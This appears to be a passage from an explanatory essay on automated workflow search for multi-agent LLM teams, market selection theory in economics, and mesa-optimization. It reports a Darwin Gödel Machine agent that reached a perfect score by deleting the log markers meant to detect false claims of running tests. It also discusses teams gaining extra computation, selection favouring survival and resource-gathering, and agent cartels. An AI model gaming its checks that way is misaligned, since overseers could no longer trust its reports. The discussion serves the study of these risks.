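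The revision loop is such a team, and it learned to do something that neither member could do alone. Each answer was limited to 5,120 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many first attempts hit the limit before they were complete. The evaluator learned to send those back. In one run it returned about nine in ten of the incomplete wrong answers but only 2 of the 99 complete ones, so it was mostly checking whether an answer was complete. The generator learned to finish an answer when it was probably right and otherwise to continue on the next turn. Together, these habits gave the team up to three times as many tokens to work with. When Zeng and colleagues gave the solo-trained model a longer limit, most of the team's lead disappeared at the two larger model sizes.

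In this small, harmless case, a team obtained more computation through habits that look ordinary in each member. The designers had allowed the extra turns, and the turns directly raised the score, so nothing suggests that the team would seek more computation than the problem required.

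## What does an automated search for agent workflows optimize?

Workflow search usually keeps the coding team's weights fixed and changes its *workflow*, the program that determines which agents exist, what their prompts contain, which agents read which outputs, and when the work stops.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide such a search into the set of workflows it can express, the procedure that picks the next one to try, and the function that scores it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out a loop that several methods share:

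1. The search program picks some earlier workflows and their scores from an archive.
2. A language model reads them and writes a new workflow.
3. The program runs the new workflow on validation questions with known answers and computes a score.
4. It stores the workflow with its score and returns to step 1.

Some methods discard poor workflows, while others keep them as material for later ideas. When the rounds run out, the engineers take the workflow with the highest score. They would like to find

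W* = argmax G(W, T),

the workflow W with the best true score G on task T. But the program never observes G. It observes the share of correct answers on a limited set of questions, from models that answer partly at random. The search therefore optimizes an estimate of the score, and only over the workflows that its language model happens to propose.

### Three methods from 2024

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a team as a graph. The nodes are operations, such as a call to a language model, and the edges carry information between them. The method can improve both the prompts and the connections. With d possible connections, there are 2ᵈ possible graphs (*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, 2026). Ten agents have 90 possible one-way connections, which makes about 10²⁷ graphs if loops are allowed.

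GPTSwarm doesn't try them one by one. It gives every connection a probability, initially 0.5. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what happens in each round: the program flips a weighted coin for each connection, runs the resulting team on a batch of questions, scores the answers 1 or 0, and makes a policy-gradient update. If a single adjustable number θ sets a connection's probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the average update to θ is proportional to

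p(1 − p)(u₁ − u₀),

where u₁ is the team's average score with the connection and u₀ its average score without it. If the team solves 60 percent of the questions with the connection and 56 percent without it, the first update averages 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 in favour of keeping it.

The policy-gradient identity from joint training also applies to GPTSwarm, with connections in place of agents. GPTSwarm can therefore stop at a local optimum, as a jointly trained team can.

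*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that this search did more to make teams cheaper to run, by removing connections, than to make them more accurate. *The Society of HiveMind* (2025) repeated a stress test by Zhuge and colleagues in which some agents answer maliciously. Teams with unoptimized connections lost 10 to 15 percent of their performance, while optimized teams stayed stable. The search may have cut off the malicious agents, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the team adapts to them.

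Hu and colleagues search over whole programs. They first fill an archive with hand-designed agents, such as one that reasons step by step and one that takes the most common of several answers. A *meta-agent*, a language model that designs other agents, reads the archive, describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent, programs it, and twice checks that the design is novel. The search program then runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to fix it. Every working agent enters the archive, however low its score.

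The meta-agent was GPT-4, and the agents it designed ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The search took 25 rounds on visual puzzles and 30 on each of the other subjects. The best puzzle solver combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored highly at first. On separate test questions, the best agent found for mathematics scored 53.4 percent, against 39.0 for the best hand-designed one. The lead in science was only 3 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 3 points.

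Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, arrange the candidates in a tree, in which each node is a complete workflow and its children are edited versions of it. Their method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs:

1. The program selects a workflow to edit from the best so far and the blank starting template. Higher scores make selection more likely, but every candidate keeps a chance. With the published settings and scores in percentage points, three workflows that scored 80, 78 and 70 would have probabilities of about 61, 31 and 8 percent.
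2. A language model reads the workflow's logs and the record of earlier edits, then makes one change to a prompt or to the code.
3. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
4. It records whether the change helped, so that the language model can take this into account the next time it edits the same workflow.

The search runs for at most 20 rounds. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a 20-round search cost about $44. In one run on school mathematics, the language model added a reviewer that changed carefully produced answers without doing any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell.

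Later papers have compared these methods with each other and with much simpler ones. The table gives average scores from *AFlow*, *JUDGEFLOW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In all three comparisons, the workflows ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | *AFlow*, six benchmarks | *JUDGEFLOW*, four benchmarks | *AgentFactory*, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
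| One direct answer | 72.8 | 74.3 | 67.7 |
| Most common of several answers | 76.0 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| GPTSwarm | – | 75.9 | – |
| Hu and colleagues' search | 67.2 | 73.2 | 76.7 |
| AFlow | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.5 |

AFlow scores 3 to 4 points higher than taking the most common answer in each comparison. GPTSwarm scores barely higher, and Hu and colleagues' search does worse than a single direct answer in two of the three comparisons. Researchers who developed a competing method ran each comparison, and they had little reason to get the best out of the older methods. Still, a search that starts with good hand-designed agents in its archive could return one of them, so if it returns something worse, its validation scores were misleading.

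### Thirty equally good workflows

Suppose a search tests 30 workflows on 100 questions each, and every workflow has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 50 + 2.04 × 5 = 60 percent. On new questions, the workflow with that score will get about 50 percent right, like the others. A graph of the best score so far would rise from about 50 to 60 percent even though no workflow was better than the rest.

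Real workflows do differ. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points, and the winner scores about 64. Half of the variance is noise, so the winner's true accuracy averages about 57, while the best of the 30 is truly at about 60. With 1,000 questions per workflow, the winner would average 59.7. (If all the workflows answer the same questions and find the same ones hard, noise affects their ranking less than this.)

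AFlow runs each workflow five times, which averages out the randomness in the models' answers but not the luck of which questions are in the validation set. It selects those questions by keeping the ones on which the blank template's score varied most between runs. This makes differences between workflows easier to see, but the search then maximizes accuracy on these unstable questions, which may differ from accuracy on the whole task. Hu and colleagues used only 20 validation puzzles. For an agent that solves a tenth of such puzzles, the choice of puzzles alone can produce a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

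Noise doesn't explain the main gains, because the researchers measured them on separate test questions. Hu and colleagues' lead of 14.4 points in mathematics is far outside the margins of error. But they used test scores to choose three puzzle-solving agents for further tests, so the best one's reported score of 13.7 percent on GPT-3.5 is probably too high.

The example also shows that selection alone optimizes weakly. In the version where the workflows truly differ, trying 1,000 of them instead of 30 would raise the winner's true accuracy only from about 57 to 61.5 percent. A search that learns from its failures can do better, since an error log contains much more information than a score. But *BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) claims that earlier methods, including the three from 2024, often perform no better than random sampling.

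Yuan and colleagues treat the search as sampling from a distribution:

q(W) ∝ p(W) · e^R(W)

Here p(W) is the probability that the language model would write workflow W anyway, and R(W) is its validation accuracy, between 0 and 1. The factor e^R is about 2.7 times as large for a perfect workflow as for one that fails every question, and only about 1.1 times as large at 90 percent accuracy as at 80 percent. The distribution therefore depends far more on what the language model already tends to write than on the score. BayesFlow selects more strongly at the end, when it returns the highest-scoring workflow it has generated.

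The workflow a search finds can also be far from the best one. *FLOWBOT* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared AFlow with its own method, using the same model for both. On a reading benchmark, AFlow's workflow scored 79.7 and FLOWBOT's scored 92.3. AFlow searches over code, which can express nearly any workflow, so its search space in principle included a much better one. In the optimality claim, ε was therefore at least 0.126.

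### Finding the step that failed

A single score doesn't identify which part of a workflow caused a failure, which is the credit-assignment problem again. Ma and colleagues build workflows from blocks, and for each failed question, a language model judge ranks the blocks from most to least responsible. The program adds up each block's ranks, and the search next changes the block with the lowest total.

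Suppose the coding team fails three times and the judge gives the planner ranks 1, 2 and 1, the coder 2, 1 and 3, and the tester 3, 3 and 2. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so the search works on the planner. Unlike a difference reward, a rank is only the judge's opinion, because nobody reruns the task with a different planner. Adding up ranks over many failures reduces the effect of single misjudgments, but not of a consistent bias. On the same four benchmarks, JudgeFlow averaged 82.2 percent and AFlow averaged 78.7 percent.

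FlowBot searches in two loops. The outer loop changes the list of steps, and the inner loop rewrites the prompt for each step. Both use "textual gradients", which are written suggestions from a language model about how a step's output should change. The program works backwards from the final answer, giving each step the suggestions made for the step after it.

In one run, the question was when a university was founded. The fourth step correctly extracted 1846, but the fifth, which was supposed to verify the answer, introduced an error, and the workflow returned 1865. A score of 0 would count equally against every step, whereas a trace of the intermediate answers lets the search concentrate on the faulty verifier. Across six benchmarks, FlowBot averaged 84.8 against 80.5 for AFlow with the same model, although AFlow did slightly better on the two coding benchmarks. FlowBot also needed about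 55,000 model calls to reach its best validation scores, compared with 338,000 for AFlow. *FlowScout* (2026) similarly uses records of past tasks to guide a search over workflows that call tools.

Unlike searches that keep the models frozen, AgentFactory lets a language model propose fine-tuning one of the team's models, as well as changing the workflow, in each of up to 20 rounds. On a set of finance questions, changes to the workflow raised accuracy from 62.3 to 66.7 percent in four rounds, and fine-tuning on financial data then raised it to 72.5 percent. After the system passed its accuracy target of 75 percent, the search then cut running cost, its second target, from $1.14 to $0.60.

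### Trained designers and workflows that change at run time

In most of these methods, the model that designs workflows is frozen, so the search doesn't make it better at design. *Weak-for-Strong* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a weak model to write workflows for a stronger model, whose weights don't change. The designer writes a program, receives feedback on how well the stronger model performs with it, and revises it over several turns. Training can then build any habit that raises the score into the designer's weights, and the habit can reappear in workflows for other tasks. The designer is much like the trained planner of a team with frozen workers. If the designer learned to give every workflow generous access to computing time, engineers could remove that access from one program, but the designer might include it in the next.

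A search can also continue after the engineers put the team to work. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of 77 works and resources, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish *static* methods, which fix a reusable template in advance, from *dynamic* ones, which choose, generate or edit the workflow for each task. They also distinguish between the template, the graph that a particular run uses, and the record of what happens in that run. An engineer can study a static method's template before anyone uses it, but a dynamic method might give the coding team two testers for one task and none for the next, so the engineer must also examine whatever makes that choice.

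*Reinforced Collaboration in Multi-Agent Flow Networks* (2026) trains a policy that picks an agent for each step of a plan as the work proceeds. *HierFlow* (2026) runs a small tree search for every subtask. It generates several ways to do the subtask, tests them and keeps the one with the highest score. A system like HierFlow is therefore designed to run the kind of search the mechanism claim describes. But each search covers only ways to carry out one subtask, and it doesn't show that the team pursues any goal beyond that subtask.

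Other systems edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The program then tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.

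The underlying models stayed frozen. After 80 rounds, the share of solved problems rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a benchmark covering several programming languages. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. The agent is a single system rather than a team, but the same kind of search could edit the program that connects a planner, a coder and a tester.

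The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so the outer process remains separate from the agents it shapes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, so the agent is partly its own optimizer.

### Compared with joint training

These searches try between 20 and 80 complete designs, whereas joint training makes small changes to billions of weights, often over many thousands of episodes. Running AFlow to the end on six benchmarks still took 803,000 model calls and about $350 in FlowBot's comparison. Most of that money went to measuring a few candidates, so a search explores far fewer possibilities than training does. The language model that proposes the designs partly makes up for this because it has already learned many sensible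 ones.

When the models are frozen, the search doesn't change their weights, so any new tendency must come from the program or from prompts that bring out something the models could already do. If the search found that the coding team does better with more computing time, the planner's prompt might contain a sentence telling it to ask for more. An engineer could find that sentence and delete it, which is much harder with a tendency spread across a network's weights. Hu and colleagues consider this readability a safety advantage, though an engineer can't predict everything a model will do from reading its prompt.

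An automated search also fits a workflow to the models it uses, much as training fits a Hanabi player's conventions to its training partners. Using DeepSeek-V2.5, AFlow found a workflow that scored 94.7 percent on a coding benchmark. The same workflow scored 90.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini, below both the best hand-designed method (91.6) and the workflow AFlow found for GPT-4o-mini (94.7). Most transfers went better than this one, but an engineer who replaces the coder with a stronger model may need to repeat the search.

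### Exploited scores and extra resources

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper documents a case of a search exploiting its score. Coding agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran, and Zhang and colleagues used their method to reduce this fault. The score relied on markers in the agent's logs to detect real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect false claims. It could do this because it was allowed to edit the code that produced the evidence for its score. The coding team's acceptance tests are harder to exploit in this way because the agents can't see or change them.

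Searches that score only accuracy also tend to find workflows that use more computation. Hu and colleagues' meta-agent soon settled on producing several answers, refining them and combining the best. AFlow arrived at a similar design even without a ready-made component for combining answers. In AgentFactory's comparison on GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's workflows cost about six times as much to run as asking the model directly, and Hu and colleagues' cost about seven times as much. AgentFactory, which included cost in its target and could use a cheaper fine-tuned model, cost a third as much as AFlow and was more accurate. The extra computation in AFlow's and Hu and colleagues' workflows directly raised accuracy and stopped once each question was answered.

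Neither Hu and colleagues nor the AFlow paper reports a workflow that gathered resources for later use or avoided shutdown. Their experiments could hardly have produced one, since the workflows answered separate questions, kept nothing between questions, and had no shutdown to avoid. Hu and colleagues also ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. The absence of such behaviour is therefore weak evidence about searches over teams that work for weeks with their own accounts and servers.

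The Darwin Gödel Machine comes a little closer to selecting for survival. An agent enters the archive only if it can still edit code, because otherwise it couldn't produce offspring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Lines that keep producing good variants therefore last longer, but its designers wrote that preference into the search.

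An ordinary flaw in the test setup could produce resource-gathering that nobody intended. Suppose the coding team's validation tasks all run on one server, and files left from one task help with the next. Workflows that save files would score higher, and the search would keep them, even if no agent had a goal of acquiring storage. If the engineers wiped the server before every task, saving files would no longer raise scores.

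## Does market selection make firms behave as profit maximizers?

A workflow search can keep designs that gather resources even if no agent in them wants resources. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether competition similarly selects for firms that maximize profit. Firms that lose money close, while profitable ones grow and attract imitators. If only profit maximizers survive, then selection on one measure can produce firms that act as optimizers, whatever the people in them want.

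### Survivors without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began with the problem that managers often cannot use "maximize profit" as a guide to action. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results. One action may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of a heavy loss, and it makes no sense to call either range the maximum.

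He therefore looked at results instead of motives. A firm survives if it makes a profit, which requires it to do better than its actual competitors but not to do as well as possible.

In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every manager says this won't change how many people the firm employs. Firms that already use less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even if no firm has changed its methods.

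Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian imagined a million pairs of Parisians tossing coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Real managers have aims, and Alchian thought they mostly imitate successful firms or use trial and error. He compared a firm using trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound. A jointly trained team can get stuck at a local optimum in the same way. Alchian concluded that economists could predict which kinds of firm would become more common after a change in wages or taxes, but he warned them against assuming that firms approach the best possible action, because selection only operates on actions that somebody has tried.

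Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that firms whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources. Economists may therefore assume that firms act as if they were maximizing expected returns. He compared asking business people how they make decisions to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. In the terms used for agent teams, he made the prediction claim and thought the mechanism claim didn't matter. But Alchian's argument doesn't establish Friedman's conclusion, because a firm can do better than its competitors without doing as well as possible. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximization nevertheless claim Alchian as their own.

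### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a market can look rational even if its consumers aren't. He imagined a consumer who chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the combinations of goods they can afford (Peck, 2006, *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*).

Suppose a household has $30 for onions and bread, and onions cost $1 a pound. It can afford at most 30 pounds of onions, and its random choices average a third of that, or 10 pounds. If the price doubles, it can afford at most 15 pounds and buys 5 on average. The household buys less when the price rises, as economic theory predicts, but only because it can afford less.

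*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains that Becker's argument about producers depends instead on firms being unable to run losses forever. When the price of a product rises, more production methods become profitable, so more firms can stay in business. When the price falls, some firms close. Supply therefore rises and falls with price even if no firm maximizes anything.

Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true of the slope of the demand curve but doesn't show that the market allocates goods efficiently. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's consumers take prices as given, so somebody must still notice changes in demand and set prices sensibly.

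Becker meant to defend standard economics, but his result also removes one kind of evidence for maximization. If random choice would produce the same response to a price rise, that response can't show that anybody is maximizing. Likewise, an engineer who saw a team of agents buy less computing time after its price rose would learn that the team has a budget, but nothing about its goals.

### What selection needs

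Sidney Winter examined the selection argument in a 1964 essay, and again with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book. The argument needs at least four conditions:

- Variation. Some firm must already be using the best decision rule, since selection can't spread a rule that nobody has tried.
- Stable routines. A firm that succeeds this year must behave in much the same way next year, or its growth won't make the successful behaviour more common.
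- Growth tied to profit. Profitable firms must expand. An owner who spends all the profits on a yacht leaves the firm the same size.
- A steady environment. The most profitable rule must stay the most profitable long enough to spread.

If these conditions hold, maximizers that reinvest their profits should grow fastest, until they dominate the market. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) associates this version of the argument with Winter and Nelson, who also saw that it is weakened because the ranking of rules by profitability may change with the market.

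A steady environment also makes the result less informative. Suppose one bakery always bakes 100 loaves, which happens to be the most profitable number at the current price of flour. Its rival works out the best number every morning and also gets 100. Both make the same profit, so selection doesn't favour either. If the price of flour doubles, only the rival adjusts. An economist who assumed that both bakeries were maximizers would have predicted their output correctly until then. The coding team could likewise perform well under training conditions but fail to adjust when conditions change.

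Tjalling Koopmans argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their models, because it leads to maximization only in certain circumstances.

### A favourable bet

Even strict selection on profits can spread behaviour that doesn't maximize expected profit. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly make a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so a bettor who wants the highest expected profit stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, the average fortune of these bettors is 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 times what they started with, but only 0.6¹⁰ of them, or 0.6 percent, have any money left.

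A bettor can instead stake a fraction f of the current fortune, which is then multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Since about 60 percent of the rounds are wins in the long run, the fortune's growth rate per round approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2 and growth of about 2 percent a round.

| Share staked | Growth of the average fortune, per round | Long-run growth of a typical fortune, per round |
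|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

The average fortune is higher than the typical one because a few bettors win enormous amounts. Over many rounds, selection favours the bettors who stake 20 percent, although their expected profit is the lowest in the table.

After a few rounds, an observer who studied only the richest bettors could conclude that selection rewards maximizing expected profit. Suppose 1,000 bettors stake all their money each round and another 1,000 stake 20 percent, with everyone starting with $1 and making separate bets. After ten rounds, about six of those who stake everything still have money, with $1,024 each. Together they hold about $6,200, while all 1,000 of those who stake 20 percent hold a total of about $1,500. By round 20, the chance that anyone who stakes everything still has money is below 4 percent.

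### Do markets reward accurate beliefs?

Staking 20 percent is equivalent to betting 60 percent of the fortune on a win and 40 percent on a loss, each at even money. The fastest-growing rule therefore divides the fortune in proportion to the true probabilities. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that if all investors save the same share of their wealth, those who follow this kind of rule eventually hold all the wealth.

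If no investor follows this rule, those with accurate beliefs can lose to those with mistaken ones. An investor who wrongly thinks the probability of winning is 0.55, and splits their money 55 to 45 between bets on winning and losing, gains 1.5 percent a round. Another who knows the probability is 0.6, but enjoys risk and stakes half their money, loses 3.3 percent a round.

Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 article *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* restored part of the original claim. He let investors choose how much to save and assumed they could trade on every possible event. Under these assumptions, investors who predict accurately drive out equally patient investors who don't. So although both articles measure success by wealth, the rule that survives depends on how investors save and what they can trade.

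### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

Firms face a similar conflict between profit and survival. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly around an average. The firm adds its earnings to a reserve, pays its investors from that reserve, and fails if the reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of payments to investors, with later payments counting for less.

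A larger reserve makes failure less likely, but money kept in the reserve isn't paid to investors. Because extra capital brings smaller and smaller benefits, a profit-maximizing firm lets its reserve grow to a certain level, b*, and pays out everything above it. Since the reserve never exceeds b*, a long enough run of losses will use it up, and Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails in finite time with probability 1. A firm that steadily pays out less than its average earnings can build an ever larger reserve, so it has some chance of surviving forever.

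Suppose a firm of fixed size earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and its investors discount future payments at 5 percent a year. The model then gives b* = $84 million. A maximizer that starts with that reserve is worth $200 million to its investors and lasts about 120 years on average. A firm that starts with the same reserve and pays out a constant $6 million a year is worth only about $109 million, but it has an 81 percent chance of never failing.

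The capital market doesn't necessarily remove the cautious firm. If the best firms could earn more than investors demand, a firm can earn less than it could and still raise money. Dutta and Radner show that if new firms vary enough in their behaviour, nearly all the firms that survive in the long run will be ones that didn't maximize profit. This remains true when new maximizers keep entering the market, because they keep failing too.

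This is a serious objection to Friedman's inference from survival to maximization, but "a long time" may be very long. If an industry's maximizers last for 120 years, a theorem about their eventual failure has little bearing on the industry over 20. A buyer could also take over the cautious firm and pay out its reserve. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model and acknowledge that including them might change the results.

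### Maximizing firms in an inefficient market

Blume and Easley's 2002 model is more favourable to profit maximizers. It has no random losses, and firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of the capital shrinks to nothing.

Which firms survive depends as much on their owners' patience as on their profits. A firm drives out another if it has a higher βR, where R is the firm's return and β measures how much its owner values next year's consumption relative to this year's. Suppose one firm turns $1.00 into $1.10 a year and its owner has β = 0.90, while another turns $1.00 into $1.06 and its owner has β = 0.95. The products are 0.99 and 1.007, so the second firm drives out the first even though it is less profitable.

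Even when only profit maximizers survive, the market as a whole may not behave as economists would expect a market of maximizers to behave. As firms of one type grow, they produce more, the price of their product falls, and other firms become more profitable. If prices react strongly enough, output and prices can cycle forever. Blume and Easley give an example in which the economy produces less than it could with the same resources, although every firm with any capital is a maximizer. Selection in this model favors maximizing firms but does not make the economy as a whole optimal. The power-seeking argument requires an optimal whole, though its members can be ordinary.

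The selection argument still fails when a capital market is added. If all investors predict correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree and the available contracts don't cover every risk, those with mistaken beliefs can grow richer and keep unprofitable firms in business.

### How strict is selection among real firms?

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, whereas they should be about equally productive if competition left only firms close to the best possible. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Such gaps tend to persist from year to year. Better machines or more skilled workers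 that the data don't capture may explain part of the difference, but it is large enough to suggest that firms can survive despite a lot of inefficiency.

Selection also acts on profit, which isn't the same as productivity. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two in a 2008 study of plants making simple products such as concrete and ice, for which they could measure physical output. Differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers can outlast an efficient one without them. New plants were at least as efficient as established ones but charged less, so revenue data made them look less productive than they were.

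### A market of language-model agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied market selection to AI agents. All the agents use the same language model with frozen weights. Each has a fixed bid, an amount of virtual money, and two prompts, one that determines when it offers to act and another that determines what it does.

At every step of a task, the system runs an auction among the agents that offer to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act receives the reward for the task. Suppose a planner bids 2, a coder bids 5 and a tester bids 7, and finished code that passes earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the coder, for a profit of 3. The coder pays 5 and receives 7, for a profit of 2, and the tester pays 7 and receives 10, for a profit of 3. If the code fails, only the tester loses money,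 even if the coder caused the fault. The coder starts to lose money only when testers bid less than 5 to follow it.

Agents also pay rent periodically, and the program replaces those that run out of money with altered copies of the richest agent or corrected versions of failed ones. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it offers to act, which guarantees it a trial. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a forerunner, Hayek4, in which agents likewise paid the previous winner and rich agents had offspring. Each Hayek4 agent, however, was a simple rule for rewriting text. In *Diagon* (2026), a marketplace where agents hire one another, the market regularly removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

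The agents in *Economy of Minds* don't choose their bids, so selection can work without any of them trying to make money. The process resembles Alchian's travellers example, except that a language model writes the new prompts using a partial diagnosis of what went wrong.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. Their main comparisons often use its best run, which can differ a lot from the average:

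| Task | Comparison system | Market, average | Market, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 51.9% (one unrestricted agent) | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Finance, accuracy | 45.0% (one unrestricted agent) | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 1.8% (self-improving agents, average) | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 43.1 (one unrestricted agent) | 39.3 | – |
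| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 930 (evolutionary coding agent) | 673 | 657 |

In mathematics, the market's agents started at 15.9 percent and could write only short outputs, so even the average run improved greatly. But the average is 8 points below the single agent's score. The finance and science tests had only 20 tasks each, and the best science score came from solving four. The lower data-transfer cost is more convincing because the market reached it in 30 attempts, while the comparison system had 300. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that such markets have so far had 10 to 17 agents, and that the researchers still plan to compare them with single models given the same amount of computing.

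Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time on the finance tasks. Average accuracy fell from 52.5 percent to 48.0 without auctions, 33.5 without copies of rich agents, and 26.0 without corrected versions of failed agents. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts and keeping the good ones, much as in workflow search, and relatively little from the bidding.

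Their theory makes the dependence on Winter's conditions explicit. They prove that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent if the same situation keeps recurring, payoffs don't change, and agents close to the best keep entering. They also prove that the whole system is nearly optimal if every auction winner is nearly the best choice, but this result assumes the near-optimal choices that selection is supposed to produce.

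Selection kept the finance agents specialized. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist that could use every tool, its descendants briefly multiplied and then fell to one, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. In the science tasks, one family of agents took over much of the work. Nine of the eleven successful training episodes depended on descendants of a single derivation agent, whose prompt grew to include checks that a separate verifier had previously made.

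Selection can also act on groups. If several agents coordinate their bids and share money, payments between them cancel out, so the group's survival depends only on its income from outsiders and its payments to them. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy is certain to remove such a cartel if every part of it that might survive loses money to outsiders, but a cartel that at least breaks even may persist. For example, a coder could pay far too much for the right to act, while the planner that receives the payment returns most of it. An observer who looked only at the coder's bids would expect it to go bankrupt. The agents in these experiments couldn't collude deliberately because their bids were fixed. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), by contrast, training directly shapes how agents bid.

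## Does the goal of training become the goal of the team?

Joint training and workflow search select teams of agents for high scores. A selected team may be pursuing a high score, but selection alone doesn't show that it is. A firm can survive for decades on its profits even if nobody in it tries to maximize them, and a team may likewise score well even if none of its agents tries to maximize the score.

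*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person compared possible caps and chose one that would, but the cap itself doesn't compare anything. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search for ways to meet an objective they represent. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and the network it produces may or may not be. If the network is one, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, which is the inner optimizer of the mechanism claim. Engineers choose the training objective but can't directly choose the inner optimizer's objective, which is whichever one happened to produce good scores.

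### A shop that runs on two rules

Suppose two agents manage a coffee bean shop's stock. The stock agent sees the shelves and can send requests to the buyer agent, which can order from the supplier. Engineers train both on one shared reward, the shop's profit. Throughout training, the shop sells 10 bags a day at $10 each. The supplier charges $6 a bag plus $25 per delivery, and the beans arrive two days after an order. Storing a bag costs $0.20 a day.

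After a lot of trial and error, the agents have learned two rules:

- Stock agent: when 20 bags are left, send a request.
- Buyer agent: after a request, order 50 bags.

Under these conditions, the shop could not earn more with any other rules. The 20 bags last exactly until the delivery arrives. Ordering Q bags at a time costs 25 × 10/Q dollars a day in delivery fees and 0.2 × Q/2 dollars a day in storage, and the total is lowest at Q = √(2 × 25 × 10/0.2) = 50. The shop makes $40 a day on its sales, spends $10 on deliveries and storage, and keeps $30.

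Then the supplier closes, and its replacement takes four days to deliver. The stock agent still waits until 20 bags are left before sending its request, so the shelves are empty for two days out of every seven and profit falls to about $21 a day. Sending the request at 40 bags would restore the $30 a day, but neither agent makes that change, because neither rule depends on the delivery time. If the new supplier also charges $11 a bag, the buyer agent keeps ordering even though the shop loses money on every sale.

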